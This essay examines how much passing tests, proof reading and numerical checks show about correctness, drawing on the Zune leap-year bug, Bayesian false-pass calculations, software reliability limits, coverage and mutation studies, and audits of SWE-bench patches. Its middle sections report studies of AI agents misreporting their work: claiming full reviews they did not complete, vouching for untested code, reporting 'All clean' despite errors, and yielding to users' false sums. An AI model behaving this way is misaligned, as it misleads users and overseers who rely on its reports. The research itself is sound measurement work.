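# How much a recheck can show: tests, proofs and computer arithmetic

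## What it means to recheck a claim

Rechecking a claim means examining it again by running, reading or computing something, rather than by considering who made it. Programmers do this when they rerun a program's tests, and mathematicians when they go back through a proof line by line. For some claims the recheck covers everything in dispute, but for many others it covers only a part, so it can pass even though the claim is false. How much a passed or failed recheck should change confidence in the claim depends on how much it leaves out and how often errors occur in that part.

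Suppose an AI assistant writes a function that converts a running count of days into a year and a day of that year. The assistant says the function is correct because all 20 of its tests pass, but the user says it is wrong. The obvious next step is to rerun the tests, which will presumably pass again.

Now suppose the two disagree about 17 × 24 instead. Whoever redoes the sum gets 340 + 68 = 408, and with that has examined the whole claim. (This doesn't guarantee that the party in the right will stick to the answer. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, put language models under pressure in four scenes, in one of which a contemptuous user insists that 5 × 9 = 54. Models released since mid-2025 gave way 23 percent of the time, though that figure pools all four scenes and the others contain no sum to redo.)

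The *target claim* is the claim the parties disagree about, such as "this function is correct". The *checked statement* is what a check actually tests, which may be narrower, such as "this function gives the expected output on these 20 inputs". The two are the same for 17 × 24 but not for the function, so the claim about the function is only *partially checkable*, meaning that the available check can pass even though the claim is false. Such a pass is a *false pass*, and the *false-pass rate* is the proportion of false claims that pass. A *false alarm* occurs when a check fails even though the target claim is true.

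The date function is modeled on real code that froze some of Microsoft's Zune music players on 31 December 2008 until the next day. As Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* explains, the code started with the number of days since the start of 1980 and subtracted a year at a time while more than 365 days remained. In a leap year it subtracted 366 days, but only if more than 366 remained. On the last day of a leap year exactly 366 remain, so the loop kept running without subtracting anything and never ended. The code handled every other day correctly. It fails on only one of the 1,461 days in a four-year cycle, so a test of 20 different dates picked at random from the cycle would miss the bug about 98.6 percent of the time.

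Few programmers pick test dates at random, and careful ones try the awkward days first, but many are not careful. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year* describes developers who say "We have unit tests" (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) but mostly stare blankly when asked whether those tests include 29 February and 31 December. A faulty date function can also look correct. *It’s About Time*, a study of 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects, found that most were in a single function and took only a few changed lines to fix.

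Running tests is one of four partial checks that matter here. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. The *test oracle* is whatever determines which output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a human has to judge the output if nobody has automated the oracle.

Reading a proof means checking whether each step of an argument, written in ordinary language and formulas, follows from what comes before it. Readers miss gaps, and writers skip what seems obvious to them. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described a programmer who finds a loop obviously correct as making "an unconscious appeal to a theorem he knows".

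A numerical check computes a disputed value, or both sides of a disputed equation, and compares the digits. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so different quantities can look equal, or equal quantities can look different.

Checking a formal proof means running it through a proof assistant, software that examines every step of a proof written in a strict computer language. Skipped steps are then no longer the main worry, but the formal statement may still differ from the one people meant to prove.

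### Why a complete check is often out of reach

Sometimes a test can cover every possible input. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, gives the example of a function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today. A computer can easily test all of these roughly 7.3 million dates, and the Zune's fault would turn up at the first leap year in the range. The test still needs 7.3 million correct answers to compare against, which could come from a second program that does the same job. But once every date has been tested, the checked statement is very nearly the same as the target claim.

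Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. In a message that Watanabe (2015) answered on a C++ programmers' mailing list, Paul Bristow estimated that a function could be tested on every 32-bit floating-point number (a computer's stand-in for a real number, with a fixed number of significant digits), but that testing all the 64-bit ones would take about 50 years. A function of two 64-bit inputs, such as one that counts the seconds between two timestamps, has $2^{128}$ cases, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. At Bristow's pace, testing them all would take roughly $10^{21}$ years, too long for faster hardware to make a practical difference.

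Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every product of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ such products, and at some tens of microseconds each they would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that the circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, yet its owner would want every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. He also concluded that a tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only check a sample. He thought the solution was to look inside the circuit and reason from how it is built.

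Reasoning about the code has a limit too. Henry Gordon Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. Computer scientists now put it roughly like this: if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Meeting a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, is such a property unless every program meets the specification or none does.

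Suppose a procedure could always recognize whether a program computes squares. For any program A and input i, we can build a new program that accepts a number n, runs A on i, ignores the result, and returns n². The new program computes squares if A eventually stops on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. So the procedure would also tell us, for every program and every input, whether the program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no procedure can always recognize programs that compute squares. The same argument works for programs that compute payrolls or calendar dates.

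Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular function is correct. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The theorem also doesn't rule out tools that may answer "don't know". In a comment on the Princeton CITP post, Pedro Vasconcelos noted that automatic analysis of the Zune code would reveal a path through the loop that changes neither of its variables. Finding that path requires no test on 31 December. A complete check of the assistant's function may well exist, but the parties can't count on having one, and in most disputes they have a test run instead.

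### What a pass or a failure is worth

Let p be the probability, before the check, that the target claim is true. Let s be the rate at which true claims pass and f the false-pass rate. The chance that the claim is true and passes is ps; the chance that it is false and passes anyway is (1 − p)f. After a pass, then,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose p = 0.7, s = 0.98 and f = 0.3, and consider 1,000 disputes like the one about the date function. The function is correct in 700 of them, and 686 of those pass. It is wrong in the other 300, and 90 of those pass. The probability that a function is correct, given that it passed, is therefore 686/776, or about 0.88. If more thorough tests lower f to 0.05, only 15 wrong functions pass and the probability rises to about 0.98.

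With a false-pass rate f of 30 percent, 90 of the 776 passing functions in the example are wrong, which is 12 percent, not 30. The share would be larger if wrong functions were more common to begin with. These values of f are made up for illustration. Finding real values requires counting how many wrong programs pass real tests. Adding a second set of tests lowers f by less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

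The right value of f also depends on what the user thinks is wrong. Suppose the user thinks the function hangs on the last day of a leap year, and none of the 20 tests uses such a date. Every function with only that fault will pass, so f is 1 for this dispute, and a pass leaves the probability at its starting value of 0.70, however many times the assistant reruns the tests.

A failed check is much stronger evidence than a pass, because one wrong output refutes "correct on every input", while right outputs can't establish it unless they cover every input. Dijkstra made this point when he wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". In the same 1,000 disputes with f = 0.3, 224 functions fail and only 14 of them are correct, so a failure lowers the probability that a function is correct from 0.7 to about 0.06. A pass multiplies the initial odds of 7 to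 3 by a little over three, while a failure divides them by 35.

The slogan assumes that the test is right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats test oracles, the means of deciding whether a program has passed a test, as rules of thumb that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. There is good evidence of this from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which hidden tests decide whether an AI model's change to the code is correct. Three experts had vetted each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow. For example, one set of tests imports a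 function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behavior that the description had not asked for.

The auditors chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so 59.4 percent is not a typical figure. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole set, even after expert screening. Suppose false alarms were common enough to lower s to 0.8 in the dispute over the date function. A pass would then put the probability at 0.86 instead of 0.88, but a failure would leave it at 0.40, which is a reason to look at the failing test before rewriting the function.

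### What a pass depends on

A reported pass supports a claim only if someone ran the check as reported, the checker works, and the statement it checked matches the claim.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own, seem to do fairly well on the first condition for test suites. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four of them. Its author could parse the logs of two, and those two had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. Parikh checked agents' final messages against their command logs for discrepancies, such as claims that tests pass when the agent had run none. Most of the 14 configurations had no discrepancies. However, an agent may run one version of its code and deliver another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build other agents, six reports on the newly built agents conflicted with the records. In four of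 the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

Claims to have read something are much less reliable than claims to have run a test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review jobs, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs the agent did not get to every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file was enough to count. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. On this evidence, "I went through the proof and found no gap" deserves less trust than "the test suite passes", at least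 until someone has seen the log.

Doubt about whether a result was reported accurately matters most for the best checks. Suppose that 5 percent of the time an assistant reports a pass regardless of what the check would have shown. If the check's false-pass rate f is 0.3, the probability that the function is correct after a reported pass falls only from 0.88 to 0.87. If f is 0.05, the effective false-pass rate nearly doubles, and the chance that the function is wrong after a reported pass rises from 2 percent to 4 percent.

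A checker includes the checking program, the hardware it runs on, the test oracle (the source of the expected outputs), and whatever stands between the output and the person who reads it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a tool for checking code style, and kept only the summary line of its output. The summary showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print that line while also reporting errors, and a later check found one. Wrong expected outputs are harder to notice. *It's About Time* traces many date bugs to misconceptions about how a library behaves, and a programmer who misunderstands the library while writing a function probably still misunderstands it while writing the tests.

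Most of the trouble seems to come from a mismatch between the statement checked and the claim it is meant to support. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had made about their own work and, after a user objected, admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 21, the agent misreported the outcome of a check. In 56, it made a real edit or ran a real check, then concluded without sufficient grounds that the result worked. In 71, it promised behavior under a condition that the code did not handle. The count omits claims that no user challenged, so the proportions may be off. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 37 percent contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

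One agent tested a plugin against a mock client, a dummy that stands in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try. Another agent was updating a pull request, a proposed code change awaiting approval. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Rerunning the tests would have produced the same 225 passes. The user discovered the error by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts.

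## What passing tests shows about inputs nobody tested

A test of the disputed date function might give it day 400, counting from the start of 1980, and expect the answer "1981, day 34". If the test passes and the expected answer is right, the function works on day 400. Twenty such tests on different days show that it works on those 20 days, but it doesn't logically follow that it works on any other day.

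In that sense Dijkstra's remark about testing is true, but people can still have reasons to trust well-tested software. They may be treating the tested inputs as a sample of all the others, as pollsters do with the people they reach. Or they may have looked inside the program and seen that the tests ran most of its code.

### What a run of passes implies

Suppose a program fails on a fraction q of the inputs it meets in real use, and a tester draws N inputs at random from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − q, so if the draws are independent, all N pass with probability $(1-q)^N$. The tester doesn't know q, but can ask how large it could be before N straight passes became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 percent, then

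$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 passes the 95 percent upper bound on q is about 1 percent, because a program that fails on 1 input in 100 passes 300 tests only about 5 percent of the time. After 20 passes the bound is 14 percent. Lowering it to one failure in a billion takes 3 billion passes.

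The 95 percent describes the method and not the program. Programs worse than the bound pass all N tests less than 5 percent of the time, but if a tester mostly sees terrible programs, many of those that pass may still be worse than the bound. A probability for this particular program requires a prior, meaning a statement of how likely each value of q was before the tests. The simplest is the uniform prior, which makes every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that the next M runs all pass is then

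$$P(\text{next } M \text{ pass} \mid N \text{ passed}) = \frac{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{N+M}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{N}\,dq} = \frac{N+1}{N+M+1}.$$

When M = N, this probability is about one half. A program that has passed 300 runs has roughly even odds of passing the next 300, and much worse odds of passing several thousand more.

| Passes in a row | 95% upper bound on q | Chance that the next 1,000 runs all pass (uniform prior) |
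|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2% |
| 300 | 1% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 99.99997% |

The uniform prior is pessimistic for most code, since it assumes a 50% chance that the program fails on more than half its inputs. It also assigns zero probability to q being exactly zero, which is what the assistant claims when it calls the function correct.

### One failure in a billion

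The most quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, catastrophic failures per hour of operation, though it formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that even a system failing at exactly this rate would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

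In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate something similar by testing. A system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours, so testing it until the first failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once cuts this to 114 years, but a single observed failure is still very weak evidence.

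Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the approach practical. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program met the requirement. Waiting for the last of them to appear would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system, where multiplying the mean time to failure by 3.6 took almost 12 times as much total testing, probably because common bugs turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

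Their main argument needs no extrapolation. An observer who has no prior belief and sees t hours of failure-free operation should give even odds of another t hours without failure, which is the "one half" result again with hours in place of runs. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. A strong prior can shorten this, but then the confidence comes mainly from the prior. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour median before testing starts.

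A good track record gives only limited support for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini treated each product of a development method as a trial that either meets its reliability target or doesn't. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n trials, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even if somebody could tell that the first ten products had all met their targets, the chance of success for the next would be 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that it misses.

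Neither paper sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Butler and Finelli's calculation is for software that handles inputs in real time, often ten or more a second, and they allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested faster than they normally run. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The date function is even easier to test, because a computer can call it thousands of times a second. At 1,000 tests a second, 3 billion tests take 35 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

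In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied setting the hard limits of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ that others had attributed to them. They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought this moved the doubt to the oracle and the test harness (the software that runs the tests and records the results). Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the harness records a pass whatever the program does. Three billion passes would not reduce that chance, because a broken harness would have produced the same passes.

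### Whether there is any bug at all

The user who says the date function is wrong needs only one bad date to be right, so the question is whether the failure rate q is zero. The false-pass rate f from the earlier formula is then the average of $(1-q)^N$ over the buggy programs that might have been written. If correct programs always pass (s = 1), the probability of no bug after N passes is $p/(p + (1-p)f)$.

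If the probability p that a function has no bug starts at 0.5 and the function passes 20 tests on randomly drawn inputs, the new probability depends on how often buggy programs fail. If their failure rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance f that a buggy program passes all 20 tests is 1/21, and the probability of no bug rises to 21/22, or about 0.95. If every buggy program fails on 1 input in 1,000, then f = 0.98 and the probability rises only to 0.505. The Zune bug, which affected 1 day in 1,461, is close to the second case. Passing tests on 20 random dates would raise the probability to 0.503, and reaching 0.95 would take about 4,300 dates.

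The uniform spread is only one way to represent ignorance about a failure rate, as Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. One could equally assume that the rate is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, which they think is closer to how people usually reason about software. If the failure rates of buggy programs are spread this way from one in a million to 1, 20 passes raise a 0.5 probability that the program is correct only to about 0.57. The result also depends heavily on the lowest failure rate considered possible. In their calculations, after a million passes, an assessor who started at 0.1 but ruled out failure rates below $10^{-6}$ is more confident that the program is correct than one who started at 0.5 and allowed rates down to $10^{-14}$.

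Which spread is realistic probably depends on the code's history. A first draft that nobody has run may well contain bugs that break it on half its inputs, and 20 passes are good evidence against those. Code that has been in use for years has already lost most of the bugs that affect many inputs, so any that remain are likely to affect few, and 20 more passes show very little. Finding the spread for a given kind of code requires counting, as audits of AI-written patches do.

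A weak conclusion about bugs can still go with a fairly strong one about the near future. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoided choosing a spread by looking for the worst one. Take p = 0.5 again and let $x = (1-q)^N$ be the chance that a buggy program survives N runs. The chance that a program which has survived N runs also survives the next N is

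$$\frac{1 + x^2}{1 + x},$$

which never drops below 0.83, whatever q is. For N = 20 the most damaging failure rate is about 4 percent. Programs much worse than that would probably have failed already, and programs much better will probably get through the next 20 runs as well. So if half of comparable functions are bug-free, 20 passes on random inputs justify reasonable confidence in the next 20 uses, even though they may leave "this function is correct" near a coin toss. The 0.5 has to come from somewhere, of course. Strigini and Povyakalo would take it from the record of similar products, and they concede that nobody can be certain those were bug-free either.

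The stronger claim is even harder to support for large programs. Dijkstra observed that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the chance that all of them are correct is p^N. For a program with 100 functions, each with a 0.95 chance of being correct, that is about 0.6 percent.

### Why an ordinary test suite is not a sample

All of these formulas assume that the tests were drawn independently and at random from the inputs of real use. Hardly any ordinary test suite meets this assumption, because a programmer, or now often an AI model, chooses the inputs, typically a few easy ones and a few awkward ones. If 18 of the 20 dates fall in the middle of ordinary months, those 18 may all follow the same path through the code and provide little more evidence than one test.

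The programmer has usually also edited the code until the tests passed. In the extreme case, a function that stored the 20 expected answers would pass every time and fail on nearly every other input. Only tests that played no part in writing the code are fresh draws that count toward the N in the formula. Every fix also restarts the count, since it can introduce a new bug. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

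"Real use" is hard to define. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. The inputs in real use are also not always independent. The Zune's failure rate was under 0.1 percent averaged over days, but every affected player received the same date on the same morning.

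Choosing tests deliberately instead of at random can help as well as hurt. A tester who tries 31 December of a leap year finds the Zune bug with one test, where random sampling needs thousands. Bertolino and Strigini count this as an advantage of asking whether a program has any bug at all, because testers can then target likely bugs without having to imitate real use. This advantage is hard to quantify. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that account for the distribution of inputs, but they still start from random tests. For 20 hand-picked dates, f depends on how well the tester guessed where the bugs would be, and the passes don't show how good that guess was.

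### Coverage and mutation scores

Programmers therefore often judge a test suite by how much of the program it runs. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at decision points that occur during the tests, so a condition such as "more than 366 days remain" is fully covered only if it has been both true and false.

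A single passing test can give the Zune loop 100 percent statement coverage, because any date in 1982 takes it through one leap year and one common year and runs every statement. Full branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition "more than 366 days remain" is false. That happens only when exactly 366 days remain, which is the day the loop hangs, so completing the branch coverage would reveal the bug. But neither kind of coverage detects missing code. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year can have full coverage of both kinds and still go wrong on 1 January 2101, because 2100 is not a leap year and the function has no code for centuries.

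To measure how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find bugs, researchers need many bugs, and many researchers create their own by mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as altering a constant or removing a call, and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

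Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites by picking tests at random from those of five large Java systems, and compared each suite's coverage with the number of mutants it killed. The two generally rose together when suite size was ignored, but the correlation always fell, mostly to low or moderate levels, when they compared only suites of the same size. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the type of coverage. They concluded that low coverage helps identify under-tested parts of a program, but that high coverage doesn't indicate an effective suite.

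Holding size fixed is the contentious step, because programmers usually raise coverage by adding tests. It helps show which of two 100-test suites is better, but disputes about a single program are seldom about that. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, raised this objection. It compared suites across many open-source projects, one suite per project, and found that statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than branch or path coverage did. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) revisited the problem of suite size and proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals, such as lines to cover or mutants to kill, represents a given fault.

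Evidence from real bugs is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. In the first, coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one large system and strongly in another. In the second, a study of 100 open-source Java projects, coverage did not correlate significantly with the number of bugs that appeared after release. The second comparison is rough because heavily used projects probably get both more tests and more bug reports.

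Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for a dispute with an AI assistant in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They had 11 language models, mostly from 2025, write about 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model saw the fixed version of a method in some runs and the buggy version in others. When tests were written from the fixed code, models whose tests had higher coverage tended to catch more bugs, although the correlation among suites by the same model was typically below 0.2. When tests were written from the buggy code, coverage did not reliably indicate how well they caught bugs.

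A model that reads a faulty function to work out what to test can easily mistake the function's wrong output for the expected one. The test then runs the bad line, adds to the coverage and passes. An assistant that writes a function and then its tests runs this risk whenever the function is wrong, so "100 percent coverage, all passing" is weaker evidence from that assistant than from someone who wrote the tests from the specification.

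Inozemtseva and Holmes thought mutation score might be a good substitute for coverage. If real bugs resembled mutants, the share of mutants that survive would estimate f. But Zhao and colleagues report that an earlier study by Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation between mutation score and finding real bugs could also largely disappear once suite size was fixed. Mutation testing also requires that the tests pass on the current code, so it leaves out tests that would expose an existing bug.

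Individual mutants are more useful than the score. Suppose a tool changes "more than 366" in the Zune loop to "at least 366". The mutant behaves like the original except on the last day of a leap year, when it returns day 0 of the following year instead of hanging. A suite without that date can't kill it, and a programmer who asks why it survived will write the missing test and find the original bug. But some mutants survive because they do the same thing as the original on every input, and no general procedure can identify these. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that every mutant the full suite missed was equivalent to the original, including 35 percent of the mutants for Apache POI.

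### Generating the inputs

Another remedy is to run far more tests than anyone would write by hand. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs and checks for violations. For the date function, the rule might be that it always finishes and gives a day of the year between 1 and 366. A run of 100 random dates has about a 7 percent chance of including the Zune's bad day, and a run of 10,000 has a 99.9 percent chance. The same rule would also catch the error in the "at least 366" version, which returns day 0.

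The draws are random this time, so $(1-q)^N$ applies, but q is now the rate at which generated inputs violate the stated rule. Picking dates evenly may imitate real use fairly well, but random text is a poor substitute for real input to a program that reads contracts. The rule may also be much weaker than correctness. For example, a function that returned "1980, day 1" for every input would satisfy this one.

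Comparing the function with a second implementation gives a stronger check. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for differences, using the second program as the oracle. A disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. If the outputs are decimal numbers, the tester also has to decide how close counts as equal. Agreement on N random inputs bounds how often the two programs differ. It also bounds how often the function fails, but only if the programs don't fail together, and independently written programs fail together more often than chance would predict. For example, if both programmers forgot that 2100 is not a leap year, the comparison won't reveal the error, even if it covers every affected date.

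Fuzzing runs a program on generated inputs to see whether it crashes. If a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, somebody has to decide whether to stop. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines the residual risk at that point as the probability that the next generated input exposes a vulnerability, given that none has so far. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates this risk with methods that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. Each path through the program counts as a species, and each generated input is a specimen. An input that exposes a new vulnerability also shows a new species, so the probability that the next input shows a new species is an upper bound on the residual risk.

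A crude estimate of that probability is 1/m, where m is the number of inputs since the last discovery. In Böhme's example, this estimate was about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ after 100 hours, or one discovery in 50 million inputs. A standard refinement, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of specimens. If 20 paths have each occurred exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million.

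These estimates use more of the evidence than a count of passes does. A fuzzer that is still finding new paths every few seconds has not finished, even if nothing has crashed, and the 3/N rule doesn't account for that. But the estimates measure risk only for inputs generated the way the fuzzer generates them. *Assurances in Software Testing* notes how easy it is to write a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach. An attacker who reads the code can choose an input that reaches that branch. The bound also covers only failures that the fuzzer can detect, so it would miss a date function that returns the wrong day without crashing.

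## How often code that passes its tests is wrong

The false-pass rates in the examples so far were assumptions. Researchers measure real rates by taking code that has passed its tests and checking it further with extra tests or human reviewers. Most recent measurements use SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for AI coding agents, or one of its successors.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a real issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers resolved with a pull request. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). SWE-bench then runs two groups of the project's tests, both hidden from the agent. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second already passes on the old code, and is rerun to check that the patch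 hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved if every test passes. Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks vetted by experts.

The developers wrote these tests to confirm that their own patch worked, so the tests may not catch every wrong patch that somebody else writes. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed. A patch can therefore break a feature tested in another file and still count as correct.

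Weak tests were a known problem long before SWE-bench. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites an inspection that found only 11 of 84 passing patches from older repair tools correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an old setup in which a patched PHP interpreter helped judge its own tests. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave two popular sets of short programming exercises up to 80 times as many tests, and showed that the original tests had been too weak.

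### Looking harder at patches that passed

Wang, Pradel and Liu collected the 877 patches that three AI tools had used to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks. They first ran all of each project's tests, instead of only the tests in the changed files. On average, 7.8 percent of the patches failed a test that the developers' own patch passed.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass with one of the two patches and fail with the other. These tests showed a difference in behavior for 29.6 percent of the 877. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project made clear what the code should do where the patches differed.

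One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy reported an error about imaginary coordinates even for points that had none. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. One of the undecided patches was for Matplotlib, a plotting library. It let users save a figure and load it again, but the reloaded figure lost its link to the drawing canvas. The developers' patch kept the link, though nobody had asked for that.

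Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches and estimated that 11 percent of passing patches were wrong. The same calculation would give about 31 percent if all 51 undecided patches were wrong too. Much of the uncertainty is about what "correct" means for these tasks, and more testing wouldn't remove that part.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write extra tests, and they reviewed by hand every case in which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' patch. Across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, they found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 patches that had wrongly passed. In one task, a plotting function had to handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. The original test used data with gaps in both inputs, so a patch could pass even though it crashed when only x had gaps.

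Some of the 345 patches passed instead because of a fault in the program that reads the test logs. It was written for results that fit on one line, so when a result took up two, it could read a comment as the name of the test. Fixing the program revealed 143 wrong patches.

The figure of 345 is a count, not a rate. The new tests rejected 28.4 percent of passing patches for the under-tested tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 15.7 percent for those in SWE-bench Verified. The rates for all tasks must be lower, because the original tests for these tasks had already turned out to be weak.

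*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made a much more aggressive attempt, using GPT-5 to write tests for untested code around each patch. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong versions of the developers' patch, then added tests to catch any that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place.

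Some of these rejections are debatable. One task is to make Django, a web framework, pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The original test used a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, then failed a new test that used a number. A careful programmer would probably have added the conversion, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues might have left such a patch undecided.

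The new tests could also be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked them by hand and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details specific to the developers' patch. They rewrote those tests before counting the 2,184. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683, or 15.2 percent.

The earlier *UTBoost* tests reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1 percent, so a low error rate may just mean that the auditors' tests were weak. Auditors may also count correct patches as wrong, which raises the rate. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required language models to back each alleged false pass with a counterexample. Two of its authors then reviewed 15 of these patches without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 of them wrong, and the other judged 12 wrong.

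Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-Bench, the best agent in the *SWE-ABS* comparison scored only 45.9 percent. Yu and colleagues sampled 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. In 97 of them, their new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests.

### When a maintainer would say no

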